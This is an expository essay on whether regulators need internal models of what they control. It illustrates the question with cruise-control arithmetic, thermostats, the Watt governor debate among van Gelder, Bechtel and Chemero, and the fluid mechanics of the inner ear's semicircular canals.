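# Do embodied systems need internal models? Balance, reflexes and hardware that does the work of a model

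## Regulation, feedback and what the word model can mean

Regulation means keeping a quantity within acceptable bounds despite disturbances. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, a mammal regulates the temperature of its blood, and a person standing upright regulates the tilt of the body over the feet. Engineers, physiologists and philosophers disagree about what a regulator has to contain to do this well.

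One side holds that a regulator needs an internal model, meaning something inside it that stands for the behaviour of the thing regulated, or of the world. The best-known statement of this view is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970). It offers a theorem in support and concludes that a brain, so far as it succeeds as a regulator, must learn by forming models of its surroundings. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) recasts the idea for learning machines. The other side points to bodies and devices that regulate well although nobody can find a model in them. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that artificial life, the field that studies simple simulated and robotic creatures, has produced many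 of these. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a model.

### A car on a hill

*Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) simulates a 1,600 kg car that should hold 20 metres per second (72 km/h) while the road tilts upward by 4 degrees. The car is the plant, the thing acted on. The controller receives the car's speed and sets the throttle between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). On a level road, a throttle of about 0.17 is enough to hold the speed. The hill is the disturbance, and the controller has no sensor for it.

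Near 20 m/s a single equation describes the car fairly well. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give it as

rate of change of speed = −0.01 (v − 20) − 9.8 θ + 1.32 (u − 0.17)

where v is the speed, θ the slope in radians and u the throttle. Four degrees is 0.07 radians, so the hill at first takes away 0.68 m/s of speed every second. The car's own tendency to settle, the first term, is feeble. Its time constant, the time in which a decaying signal falls to about 37% of its starting value, is 100 seconds. With the throttle fixed at 0.17 the car would roll to a halt in well under a minute.

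Feedback is control that acts on the measured difference between the actual and the wanted value. In its simplest form, proportional feedback, the correction is a fixed multiple of that difference. Let every missing metre per second add 0.5 to the throttle; the 0.5 is the gain. As the car slows on the hill the throttle opens, and the slowing stops when the extra push equals the pull of gravity. Writing e for the shortfall in speed, that happens when

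0.01 e + 1.32 × 0.5 × e = 0.68, so e ≈ 1.0 m/s.

The car climbs at about 19 m/s. The rule contains no term for slopes, and it would resist a headwind or a heavy trailer in the same way.

This controller also never gets the car back to 20 m/s while the hill lasts, because it adds throttle only when the car is below its set speed. Doubling the gain to 1.0 cuts the error to about 0.5 m/s, but no finite gain removes it. The usual remedy is integral action, a second term that adds up the error over time and opens the throttle in proportion to the total. If the car settles at a steady speed, the total must have stopped changing, which can happen only if the error is zero. Murray and Åström find that with this term the speed error stays below 1 m/s and the car is back at its set speed after 20 seconds.

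Åström and Murray point out that this kind of proportional-plus-integral controller makes no prediction. Adding a derivative term, which extrapolates the present error along a straight line, gives the PID controller. The ordinary industrial regulator is very simple, whatever a theorem may establish about the best possible one. Åström and Murray quote a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97% of the regulatory ones used PID.

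Feedback works less well when it arrives late. At a gain of 0.5 in the equation above, if the speed reading reaches the controller more than roughly half a second late, the speed overshoots and oscillates before settling. At a delay of about 2.4 seconds, the oscillations stop dying away. Speed builds up gradually while the throttle is open, so it already trails the throttle by about a quarter of a cycle. A delay of another quarter brings the total lag to half a cycle, and each correction then adds to the error it should have cancelled. The critical delay is close to π / (2 × 1.32 × gain), so doubling the gain, which halved the steady error, also halves the tolerable delay, to 1.2 seconds. A slow response within the plant has a similar effect even without a pure delay. In a three-stage process that Åström and Murray simulate, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave steady errors of 50%, 33% and 17%, with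 more oscillation each time, and at a gain of 8 the loop is unstable.

Feedforward control acts on a command or a measured disturbance without waiting for an error. If the car has a slope sensor and the rule "add 7.4 times the slope to the throttle", it adds 0.52 to the throttle as soon as it reaches the 4-degree hill, and in the equation its speed does not drop at all. But the 7.4 is specific to this car. It is the ratio of the deceleration per unit of slope (9.8) to the acceleration per unit of throttle (1.32), and someone has to get it right. If the rule supplies 10% too little throttle and there is no feedback, the car loses nearly 7 m/s over the next several minutes. With the proportional loop also running, it loses 0.1 m/s. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara, explains that in chemical plants feedback requires no mathematical model of the process,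 whereas feedforward requires a measurable disturbance and at least a crude model, and that in practice engineers combine the two.

Animals also use both feedback and advance signals. Conant and Ashby describe a cow whose brain contains a centre that increases heat production when the blood cools, which is feedback. But when ice-cold air streams past the cow, its brain temperature rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin have already signalled the cold. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since it can act only after an error has occurred. That is true, but the slope rule suggests that the better method needs a sensor and a correct number for each cause.

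### Predicting, inverting, estimating

Neuroscientists who look for internal models are mostly looking for richer versions of that number. Four terms come up often, and the car can illustrate three of them.

- A forward model predicts the result of a command: 0.1 more throttle, held for one second on a level road, will add 0.13 m/s.
- An inverse model computes the command needed for a wanted result: to gain 0.13 m/s in the next second, add 0.1 to the throttle. The slope rule is a tiny inverse model.
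- A state estimator infers quantities it cannot measure directly from measurements, and usually from commands, using assumed dynamics: if the throttle is 0.3 above its level-road setting and the speed is steady at 20, the slope must be about 2.3 degrees.
- An efference copy is a copy of a motor command sent to sensory circuits so that they can predict the results of the animal's own movement: a copy of the command to turn the eyes allows visual circuits to discount the sweep of the image that follows.

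An efference copy is the input to a forward model, which computes the prediction. Evidence that a brain circulates such copies does not yet show what the receiving circuit does with them.

A forward model can compensate for delay. In a Smith predictor, a scheme from the 1950s, the controller runs a model of the plant alongside the plant itself and acts on the model's immediate output. It uses the late measurement only to correct the model when the two disagree. At a gain of 0.5, a cruise control with speed readings three seconds old would oscillate more and more widely under plain feedback, but it could settle with a Smith predictor and an accurate model of the car. The same scheme has been proposed for the cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain that helps regulate movement. *Adaptive Internal Models in Neuroscience* (Broucke, 2022), a control theorist's survey, lists it among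 several proposals for what the cerebellum does. Others treat the cerebellum as an inverse model, a forward model or a state estimator, and Broucke finds no consensus.

Her own proposal depends on a further distinction, between a model of the plant and a model of the signals that reach it from outside. In the car example, the first would capture how the car responds to the throttle, and the second would capture that this road rises and dips every 400 metres. A regulator could have either without the other, so saying that it "contains a model" doesn't specify what is being modelled.

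### Five senses of "having a model"

It also leaves open whose model it is. Murray and Åström use a detailed model of engine torque, gearing and air drag to study their controller, but the controller itself consists of a couple of gains and a running total. The designer does not always need such a model either. A tuning rule for proportional control that Ziegler and Nichols published in the 1940s amounts to raising the gain until the loop oscillates and then halving it. *Living models or life modelled* (2020) finds that some discussions of the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how organisms stay within viable states, confuse models that scientists use to understand an organism with models that the organism uses to get around.

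Even with the designer out of the way, people mean at least five different things when they credit a system with a model.

- Correlation: a quantity inside the system rises and falls with a quantity outside it.
- Structural match: the states and changes of the outer system map onto states and changes of the inner one, possibly in less detail.
- Predictive component: a distinct part of the system predicts what the plant will do, or inverts it.
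- Offline use: the system can run such a part while cut off from present input.
- Attributed belief: an observer can consistently describe the system as having beliefs about its surroundings.

A controller can easily acquire an internal quantity that correlates with something outside it, as the integral term in the cruise control shows. Once the car has settled on the 4-degree hill, the running total supplies the 0.52 of throttle that the slope requires, and on a 2-degree hill it would supply half as much. The controller therefore has an internal quantity proportional to the slope, even though it has no slope sensor. However, a suitable headwind would produce the same value, and the controller does not distinguish between the two. *Living models or life modelled* argues that this sort of covariation is not representation, and that under a realist reading such models are so numerous that the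 notion becomes trivial.

A structural match asks for more, but how much more depends on the detail. Mathematicians call the relation a homomorphism. If h is the mapping from the states of the car to the states of, say, an electrical circuit, then it must make no difference whether one lets the car change and then applies h, or applies h first and lets the circuit change:

h(next state of the car) = next state of the circuit, starting from h(present state of the car).

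A capacitor that discharges with a time constant of 100 seconds matches the way a small speed error in the uncontrolled car dies out on a level road. But a circuit with only one state "matches" every car, because h can send everything to that state. Conant and Ashby's examples of models range from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, through relief maps with exaggerated heights, to subway plans that preserve only the connections, "without the appearance of any natural boundary dividing model from non-model". They also conceded that one might establish almost any claim, including the title of their own paper, by adjusting the definitions.

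The requirement for a predictive component is much stricter, because it concerns the inside of the system and an experimenter can check it. The system should have a part whose output predicts the plant's behaviour or converts wanted results into commands, and damage to that part should impair regulation in a particular way. The slope rule meets this requirement. The plain gain of 0.5 is harder to count as a model, although it turns missing speed into throttle as a crude inverse model would. A model of a car should be wrong about some cars, and it is hard to see how a gain could be false rather than just badly chosen. In a demonstration on Caltech's *Cruise control* page, the same proportional-plus-integral controller brings cars whose masses differ threefold to the same steady speed.

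Offline use is the most demanding of the five. A car would meet it if it held a map of the road, tried several throttle settings on a simulation of the next hill and then picked one. A Smith predictor need not meet it, since it may run only in step with the commands now going to the plant. Many philosophers and psychologists mean something like offline use when they speak of mental models, and a finding that some reflex depends on a forward model does not show that there is a mental model in this sense.

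Defining a model in terms of attributed beliefs is lenient in another way. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to anything that meets their definition of a good regulator. They accept that this includes a doorstop, but allow its model to be trivial because the attributed beliefs never change. We therefore learn little about a mechanism from the fact that it can be described this way, but we may learn a good deal from how much the attributed beliefs vary with the system's internal state.

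Virgo and colleagues borrow a distinction from the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris that applies to all these senses of the word, between being a model and having one. A toy sailing boat is a model of a ship, while the ship's captain has a model of it. Being a model requires only that a system resemble its target in the relevant way, and the structural match is a precise version of that resemblance. Having a model requires states within the system that encode expectations about the target, which can turn out wrong. A predictive component, online or offline, is the clearest case of having a model. Belief attribution is harder to classify. Virgo and colleagues count it as having a model, because the states they describe encode prior beliefs, but they allow that it could equally count as being one, since the observer supplies the interpretation. Bodily hardware is also hard to classify,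 because a tendon or a fluid-filled canal may closely match the dynamics of something outside it without holding any expectation that could turn out wrong.

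## Thermostats and steam governors: control driven by error alone

A mechanical room thermostat is even simpler than a cruise control. Its sensor is a bimetallic strip, two thin layers of different metals bonded together. One metal expands more than the other as they warm, so the strip bends and opens or closes an electrical contact that switches the heater. The dial sets the temperature at which this happens. The heater usually turns on at a slightly lower temperature than it turns off, for instance on at 20 °C and off at 21 °C, because otherwise it would switch on and off continually.

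Suppose it is 10 °C outside, the heater would eventually bring the room to 30 °C if left running, and the room warms and cools with a time constant of five hours. The heater then alternately runs for about 32 minutes and rests for about 29, keeping the room between 20 and 21 °C. If the temperature outside drops to 5 °C, the heater runs for 67 minutes and rests for 19, and the room stays in the same band with the dial unchanged. If it is well below freezing outside, the contact stays closed and the heater runs continuously, but the room never reaches 20 °C.

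### Kennaway's case against a model in the thermostat

In his 2009 essay "Without models", Richard Kennaway used the thermostat to attack the idea that a controller must contain a model of what it controls. Some controllers do contain models, but in his view the task does not require one. By a model he meant signals inside the controller that someone designed to relate to one another as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. This is close to a structural match with the trivial cases left out. A thermostat has no model in this sense. It has no signal for the sunshine coming through the window or the number of people in the room, and it makes no predictions. Its rule is to switch on below one temperature and off above another, and Kennaway argued that this rule is just what the device does and does not correspond to anything outside it.

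The thermostat's designer had a model. The designer had to know that the heat should come on when the room is too cold rather than too hot, that the heater was powerful enough, and where to put the sensor. Kennaway wrote, "The controller he designs does not know that; it merely does that." He rejected the idea that the thermostat has an "implicit" model, which he compared to calling a hammer a model of a nail. He thought people use that phrase when they expected to find a model and found none.

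Some simple machines do have models by his definition. Kennaway had programmed a simulated six-legged robot that uses 44 proportional controllers to walk over uneven ground towards food. He accepted that it has a limited model of itself, because it calculates the positions of its feet from its joint angles and limb lengths. But the program contains no information about the robot's mass, the shape of the ground ahead, or the wind and shoves that the simulation applies to it.

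One of the exercises that Kennaway set his readers shows how little the designer has to get right. Let the controller's output be c × (r − p), where r is the wanted value, p the measured one and c the gain. Let the plant respond according to

rate of change of p = k × output + d

where k is the strength of the plant's response and d a disturbance. If d is steady, p settles at a distance of d / (c k) from the wanted value, with a time constant of 1 / (c k). A plant that responds half as strongly doubles both numbers, but the loop still works. In this idealised case, with no delay, the only thing about the plant that the controller has to match is the sign of k.

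The sign of the thermostat's response still has to suit the plant. If someone connects the same thermostat to an air conditioner, it will cool a cold room and leave a hot one alone. The wiring therefore fits one fact about the plant, that closing the contact warms the room, so saying that the rule maps to nothing is a slight exaggeration. Kennaway could answer that fitting a thing is different from modelling it, since a keycard, one of his own examples, is not a model of the doors it opens.

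### Shared information, borrowed reliability and prediction

Several readers replied that the thermostat carries information about the room. Two things share information, in the technical sense, if learning the state of one narrows down the state of the other. One reader proposed that a controller has a model of its surroundings whenever the two share information, or equivalently, whenever someone who can inspect the controller can describe the surroundings in a shorter message than someone who can't. The thermostat's bimetallic strip easily meets this definition.

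Kennaway was willing to call the curvature of the strip a trivial model with a single variable, but he pointed out that a thermometer has the same model and controls nothing. The thermostat differs because it has a switching rule. This is a good argument that shared information is not enough for control, but it does not show that control is possible without it. Kennaway's own example illustrates this. If a candle keeps the thermostat 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the strip goes on cycling between 20 and 21 °C while the room falls to between 15 and 16 °C. The thermostat regulates the temperature of its own strip, and it regulates the room's temperature only as far as the two agree.

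The proposed definition is also too broad, as correlation was in the case of the cruise control's running total. The heater runs for longer stretches when it is colder outside, so the timing of its switching shares information with the weather, although no part of the thermostat responds to that timing. Requiring that something in the system use the information would exclude the timing, but the strip's curvature would still meet the definition because the contact depends on it.

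Other readers said that a thermostat is reliable because of how its design was chosen. Few of the possible ways of connecting a strip, a contact and a heater would regulate anything, and the ones in people's houses work because a designer chose them on the basis of evidence. Natural selection has done something similar, more crudely, for animals. On this view, a thermostat resembles a person who repeats a good decision without working it out again. Kennaway accepted this history but denied that it explains how the thermostat works. He argued that a finished device works because of what the designer put into it, however the designer arrived at it, and that inventors are sometimes wrong about why their inventions work. He had chosen his own robot's settings by physical intuition and a little trial and error.

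The two sides were largely answering different questions, one about why reliable thermostats exist and the other about how an installed thermostat works. Only the second is relevant to whether a regulator must contain a model. One reader observed that the designer's assumptions are still useful to anyone repairing a thermostat, because a fault often comes from a failed assumption. The installer assumed that the air at the strip would be about as warm as the air elsewhere, and the candle makes that assumption false.

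Even if a thermostat needs no model, it might do better with one. In a later exchange with Kennaway, the researcher Steven Byrnes imagined a thermostat with a camera and a supercomputer, a deliberately absurd device that learns to predict the temperature from what it sees. It might learn that when cocktail glasses appear, guests will soon arrive and heat the room. The house has a heater but no cooling. If the thermostat does nothing, the room is exactly right before the party and 10 degrees too warm during it. If it lets the room cool by 2 degrees beforehand, the room is 2 degrees too cold and then 8 degrees too warm. Byrnes measured the cost by squared deviations:

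- no preparation: 0² + 10² = 100
- cooling beforehand: 2² + 8² = 68

The advantage of cooling early depends on squaring the deviations, which makes one large deviation count more than two smaller ones with the same total. If the deviations were simply added, both policies would score 10. With squares, cooling early is better even if only a quarter of a degree of the early cooling lasts into the party.

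Kennaway replied that a strip and a pair of contacts were enough, and asked what was gained by controlling worse now. With a heater of adequate capacity, an ordinary thermostat keeps the room within its temperature band in any weather, and he thought half a dozen guests would not change that. This is fair for most rooms, but Byrnes had chosen a case in which the heater cannot undo the error. Once the guests have overheated the room, no rule for switching a heater will cool it. Prediction is valuable when the actuator is too weak or too slow to correct an error after it has appeared. Byrnes thought that a model could help with control but was not essential, so his example does not contradict Kennaway's main claim. A host who turns the dial down an hour before the party gets the same benefit from an ordinary thermostat, though the host is then making the prediction.

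Kennaway raised a separate problem with models that a controller learns while operating. An adaptive controller estimates the properties of the plant while controlling it. When control is good, the plant hardly varies, so its behaviour contains too little information to determine all the estimates. Some of them eventually drift so far that control fails and the plant begins to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, and control recovers until the estimates drift too far again. Engineers call this bursting. Byrnes's remedy is to let the controller occasionally depart from the action it calculates to be best, to test its model. This makes regulation somewhat worse but improves the model.

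### How the Watt governor works

The other standard example of regulation without a model is the centrifugal governor, which is older than the wall thermostat. An early textile mill might run many looms from one steam engine, and connecting another loom would slow the rest unless someone let in more steam. James Watt solved this problem with the governor, which he adapted from a device already used in windmills.

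The engine turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends hang from the spindle and swing outward and upward as it turns faster. A sleeve and a linkage connect the arms to the throttle valve in the steam pipe, so rising arms close the valve and falling arms open it. When a new loom slows the engine, the arms drop, more steam enters, and the extra force keeps the engine from slowing further.

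Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, sets out the standard equation for the arms, which is that of a pendulum swinging on a rotating shaft:

angular acceleration of the arm = s² cos θ sin θ − (g / l) sin θ − r × angular velocity of the arm

Here θ is the angle of the arm from the vertical, s the speed of the spindle in radians per second, l the length of the arm, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and r a friction constant. The first term drives the arm outward, the second pulls it back down, and the third damps its swinging. When the arm has settled, its acceleration and velocity are both zero, and if it is not hanging straight down the equation reduces to

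cos θ = g / (s² l).

If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns at 50 revolutions per minute (5.24 radians per second), cos θ = 0.71 and the arms settle at about 44 degrees. At 60 revolutions per minute (6.28 radians per second), cos θ = 0.50 and they settle at about 60 degrees. Below 42 revolutions per minute, the formula would require a cosine greater than 1, so the arms hang straight down and their angle no longer varies with the speed.

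Weinberger shows that a governor cannot keep an engine at constant speed, although many textbooks describe it as doing so. The same arms sense the speed and move the valve, so the valve can admit more steam only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly. If the extra loom needs the steam the valve admits with the arms at 55 degrees, an engine that had been running at 60 revolutions per minute will settle at about 56. The same kind of leftover error kept the proportionally controlled car below its set speed on the hill.

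Weinberger also argues that nothing inside the governor corresponds to a desired speed. The "desired speed" in the textbook equations is a placeholder for whatever speed the engine settles at under a given load. A controller with integral action differs because it keeps a running total of departures from one particular speed. In Weinberger's view, the governor matches steam to load over longer periods, because once the speed has stopped changing, the turning force from the steam must equal the resistance of the looms.

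### Van Gelder, Bechtel and the angle of the arms

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in cognitive science with his article "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995). He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change needed, adjust the valve and repeat. This device would store and manipulate representations of speed and pressure. Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps. Van Gelder suggested that the mind might be more like Watt's governor than like a computer, though he did not claim that the governor thinks.

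Van Gelder thought it misleading to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine, though that is many people's first thought. His deepest reason was that the arms and the engine continuously influence each other. The engine's speed determines how the arms move, while the arms, through the valve, determine how the speed changes. He thought this relationship was "much more subtle and complex" than one thing standing for another, and that the right way to describe it was with a pair of coupled differential equations.

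Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied that the angle of the governor's arms is a representation, though a very simple one. On his account, a representation involves what is represented (here, the speed of the flywheel), a state that carries information about it (the angle of the arms) and a user that acts on that information (the valve). The angle and the speed affect each other, but he saw no reason why this should rule out representation. One thing can stand for another because the two are coupled, and can also help to produce a response that changes what it stands for.

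Van Gelder's equations give Bechtel some support. The equation for the arm treats the speed as a given number, as though the valve were disconnected, and a separate equation describes how the engine responds to the valve. So one can analyse the arm's response to speed on its own and then close the loop. One can still say what each part contributes, even though the two constantly act on each other.

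Van Gelder also argued that the angle does not correlate properly with the speed, because the arms have weight and lag behind whenever the speed changes. For example, if the engine has just reached 60 revolutions per minute and the arms have risen only to 50 degrees, the valve is as far open as it would be at a steady 53 revolutions per minute. Bechtel answers that representations can be late or wrong. He cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that something can represent even if it never matches what it represents. On her view, an alarm built to detect radiation leaks would represent a leak each time it sounded, even if every alarm were false. For Bechtel, the lagging arms therefore misrepresent the speed temporarily. This seems to answer the objection about lag, since few people would deny that a slow thermometer measures temperature.

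Weinberger's analysis raises a difficulty that neither side considered. When the engine is running steadily, the angle of the arms depends on the load as well as the speed, because a heavier load needs more steam and therefore a lower arm. But the angle can also change when the load doesn't, which counts against saying that it represents the load. If boiler pressure falls while the same looms are running, the engine slows and the arms drop until the wider valve opening makes up for the lost pressure. The angle and speed still obey the pendulum formula, so Bechtel can still say that the angle represents speed, although the valve responds to the angle in the same way whether the load or the pressure changed.

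Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of the governor never use the word "representation". Bechtel replied that they still use the idea, since anyone explaining the device has to mention that the arms rise and fall with the flywheel's speed and that the valve depends on the arms. Watt put the arms there because the flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly. Bechtel's argument led a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument to concede, in the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), that Bechtel might be at least partly right.

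Chemero (2000), in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, set out to fill the gaps in the case against representations. He sharpened the challenge by asking what it adds to say that part of the governor represents something, once the equations describe its whole behaviour. For predicting this particular governor, it adds nothing. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the arms would reach 60 degrees at only 24 revolutions per minute, and the governor would hold the engine near that speed. Bechtel could say that the angle now misrepresents 24 revolutions per minute as 60. But the pendulum formula already gives the figure of 24, and an engineer would just say that the governor needed recalibrating.

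The representational description is more useful than the equations when the parts change. Suppose someone replaces the arms with a small generator on the spindle, whose voltage drives a motor on the valve. The pendulum equation no longer applies, but the new device regulates the engine in much the same way, because it too has a part that varies with the speed and controls the valve. Bechtel's description identifies this common feature, which the equations of either device alone do not, and it also indicates which replacements would work. The two kinds of description are then compatible, since the equations give the details of how a particular part comes to represent the speed.

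However, the word "sensor" would convey most of this. A sensor is a part whose state varies with some quantity and affects what another part does, and it can be slow or out of calibration. Bechtel describes the arm angle as a very low-level representation and contrasts it with the kind people use in planning to think about absent things. Some theorists go further and interpret the governor as making inferences about the engine, but that interpretation relies on an observer's description of the device and adds no part to it.

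Even if Bechtel is right about representation, the governor represents only the current value of a single variable, and nothing in it predicts what the engine will do next. If someone disconnects the spindle from the engine, the arms fall and swing until friction stops them. Their motion depends on gravity and the length of the arms, and would be the same whatever engine they had been regulating.

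## How the semicircular canals turn acceleration into velocity

A governor's arms follow an engine's speed because a spindle connects the two. An animal's head has no such connection to the ground, so the inner ear has to measure rotation from inside the head. It does this with the semicircular canals, small loops filled with fluid that lags behind when the head begins to turn. The head pushes on the fluid only during angular acceleration, when its rotation is speeding up or slowing down, but in most ordinary head movements the nerve signal follows angular velocity, the number of degrees the head turns per second. The fluid converts acceleration into velocity mechanically, before any nerve cell is involved.

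### The loops, the cupula and the hair cells

*Semicircular canal biomechanics in health and disease* (Rabbitt, 2018) describes three canals in each ear, the lateral, anterior and posterior, which lie in roughly perpendicular planes. Each bony canal contains a soft tube filled with endolymph, a fluid about as dense and viscous as water. A human loop has a radius of about 3.2 mm, and the narrow part of its tube has a radius of about 0.16 mm. A shared chamber, the utricle, completes all three loops.

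Each tube widens near one end into a bulb, which is completely blocked by a jelly-like partition called the cupula. The fluid can bend the cupula but cannot get past it. When the head starts to turn, the canal walls turn with it, the fluid stays behind, and the cupula bulges in the direction opposite to the turn. In the toadfish, whose canals are about the size of human ones, the cupula moves only about a thousandth of a millimetre each way when the head oscillates with a peak velocity of 10 degrees per second.

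Sensory cells called hair cells sit at the base of the cupula and project bundles of stiff hairs into it. Bending a bundle towards its tallest hair opens ion channels, and the nerve fibres attached to the cell (the afferents) fire faster. Bending it the other way slows them. Because the fibres also fire when the head is still, a single canal can signal turns in both directions. *Optimizing the vertebrate vestibular semicircular canal* (Squires, 2004) reports that fibres in the squirrel monkey fire at about 100 impulses per second at rest, and that their rate changes by about 0.24 impulses per second for each degree per second of head velocity. A turn at 60 degrees per second therefore raises or lowers the rate by about 14 impulses per second.

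Nineteenth-century physiologists disagreed about whether the fluid in the canals moves. Josef Breuer and Alexander Crum Brown thought it did, while Ernst Mach thought it only pressed on the sense organ, as Straka, Paulin and colleagues (2021) recount in *Translations of Steinhausen's Publications Provide Insight Into Their Contributions*. Between 1927 and 1933 Wilhelm Steinhausen tested this by watching the cupula of the pike, first in dead fish and then in live ones. He saw it move when the fish turned, and he related its movements to those of the eyes. If Mach had been right, the organ would have measured acceleration, because the pressure on a partition that hardly moves is proportional to acceleration. The canals instead get velocity from the distance the fluid travels.

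### Why the fluid's displacement follows velocity

Steinhausen's observations led to an equation known as the torsion-pendulum model, since it also describes a weight twisting on a wire in a thick liquid. Muller (2020), in *Mechanical aspects of the semicircular ducts in the vestibular system*, sets it out with three terms: the inertia of the fluid, the viscous drag of the duct, and the elastic pull of the cupula. Let x be the angle by which the fluid has shifted around the loop, measured relative to the canal and against the direction of the turn. While the head accelerates,

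M × (acceleration of x) + F × (rate of change of x) + S × x = M × (angular acceleration of the head).

M stands for the fluid's inertia, F for the drag and S for the stiffness of the cupula. Only their ratios matter for the timing, and these are the two time constants:

T₁ = F / S and T₂ = M / F.

The slow time constant, T₁, measures how quickly a bent cupula straightens by pushing fluid back through the narrow duct. The fast time constant, T₂, measures how quickly drag brings the fluid to the speed of the canal wall after a jolt.

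*A review of human sensory dynamics* (Nash, Cole and Bigler, 2016) lists the most widely used time constants, 5.7 s and 0.005 s, which come from Fernandez and Goldberg's work on squirrel monkeys. The slow one describes how the canal nerve's firing changes over time. Researchers cannot measure the fast one from nerve recordings, so they calculate it from the width of the duct and the viscosity of the fluid. Steer, in *Progress in Vestibular Modeling*, calculated 1/220 s (0.0045 s) for the human canal.

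Dividing the equation by F and putting in the numbers gives

0.005 × (acceleration of x) + (rate of change of x) + x / 5.7 = 0.005 × (angular acceleration of the head).

Suppose the head goes from rest to 60 degrees per second in a fifth of a second. Its acceleration is 300 degrees per second squared, so the right-hand side is 1.5. Within a few hundredths of a second the drag balances the push, and the fluid moves around the loop at about 1.5 degrees per second. When the head reaches full speed, the fluid has shifted by about 0.3 degrees. The cupula's pull is still negligible, since 0.3 / 5.7 is about 0.05, which is small compared with 1.5.

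If the head had taken twice as long to reach the same speed, its acceleration would have been half as great. The fluid would have moved half as fast for twice as long, and again shifted by about 0.3 degrees. In both cases the fluid's displacement is 0.005 times the head's velocity. The fluid's position is a running total of the head's acceleration, like the running total of speed errors kept by the cruise control in the first section. Adding up acceleration over time is called integration. In the narrow duct, a shift of 0.3 degrees is about 0.017 millimetres, and the cupula moves less because the bulb is wider.

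Drag on the fluid lets the canals turn acceleration into velocity. Without friction, the fluid would keep its orientation in space while the canal turned around it, and its displacement relative to the canal would equal the angle the head had turned. If the cupula were very stiff, its elasticity would balance the fluid's push before the fluid had moved far, and the displacement would be proportional to the head's acceleration.

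For a head that oscillates smoothly back and forth, the two constants mark the limits between which displacement follows velocity:

- lower limit: 1 / (2π × 5.7) = 0.028 cycles per second, or one cycle every 36 seconds
- upper limit: 1 / (2π × 0.005) = 32 cycles per second

At each limit, the displacement produced by a given velocity is 71% of its value in the middle of the range. It is an eighth of a cycle early at the lower limit and an eighth of a cycle late at the upper one. The two timing errors cancel at 0.94 cycles per second, close to the one cycle per second that Rabbitt gives as typical of voluntary head movements. He warns that the equation is unreliable above about 6 cycles per second, because it treats the canal as rigid, whereas the soft tube deforms at high frequencies. The upper limit of 32 cycles per second is therefore more a result of the equation than a measured limit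 of the organ.

In *Uncovering flow and deformation regimes in the coupled fluid-solid vestibular system*, Chico-Vázquez, Moulton and Vella (2025) derived the same division from the general equations of fluid flow. In their calculations, a soft cupula follows the velocity of the head and a stiff one follows its acceleration. The stiffness of the real cupula is uncertain because it is too delicate for anyone to have tested directly. One indirect estimate of its elastic modulus, a measure of stiffness, is about 5 pascals, compared with roughly 1,000 for brain tissue. Chico-Vázquez and colleagues find this implausibly low and suggest that part of the cupula's edge may be free to move, which would make an ordinary soft tissue behave like a much softer one.

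### A long turn at 60 degrees per second

The integration works well for brief movements but leaks over longer ones, because the cupula slowly returns to its resting position. Imagine someone in a swivel chair, in the dark, who quickly reaches 60 degrees per second and continues at that speed. If the signal is expressed as the head velocity it would normally indicate, it decays as

signal = 60 × e^(−t / 5.7),

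where t is the time in seconds since the turn began. After one second the signal is 50 degrees per second. After 5.7 seconds it has dropped to 22, and after 17 seconds to 3, although the chair is still turning as fast as before.

If the chair stops abruptly after 30 seconds, the head's velocity changes by −60 degrees per second. The fluid, which by then is turning with the canal, keeps moving and bends the cupula the other way. The signal jumps from almost zero to −60, just as it would if a stationary person had begun to spin in the opposite direction. It is still −22 at 5.7 seconds after the stop and takes about 19 seconds to shrink to −2. This false signal causes the illusion of turning backwards after a long rotation. The illusion generally outlasts the signal because a process in the brain called velocity storage prolongs the canals' response.

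Ordinary turns produce much smaller errors. If the same person turns at 60 degrees per second for only half a second, the cupula has little time to relax, and the false signal on stopping is only about −5 degrees per second. A long turn also causes errors in any system that estimates the angle turned by adding up the signal. The chair goes round five times in 30 seconds, a total of 1,800 degrees, but the signal adds up to only about 340 degrees. After the stop, the false signal subtracts nearly all of that.

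Steady acceleration keeps the cupula bent. *Investigation on biomechanical responses in bilateral semicircular canals and nystagmus* simulates the human canals during 30 seconds of accelerating rotation. The cupula bends further for about 20 seconds, then stays in place as its elasticity balances the push of the fluid. When the rotation becomes steady, the cupula returns to rest. With a slow time constant of 5.7 s, an acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared eventually bends the cupula as far as a sudden turn at 57 degrees per second would. The same cupula position can therefore result from either motion, just as the same running total in the cruise control could result from a hill or a headwind.

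### How slowly does the cupula return?

The 5.7 s figure is for the squirrel monkey, and the human value is disputed. Curthoys, Zee and colleagues (2025), in *Skull vibration induced nystagmus, velocity storage and self-stability*, give about 4 s, while *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception* gives a range of 3 to 7 s. Rabbitt puts the human average at 16 to 20 s. Researchers cannot record from the human canal nerve as they do in monkeys, so they estimate the human value from anatomy, eye movements and other animals.

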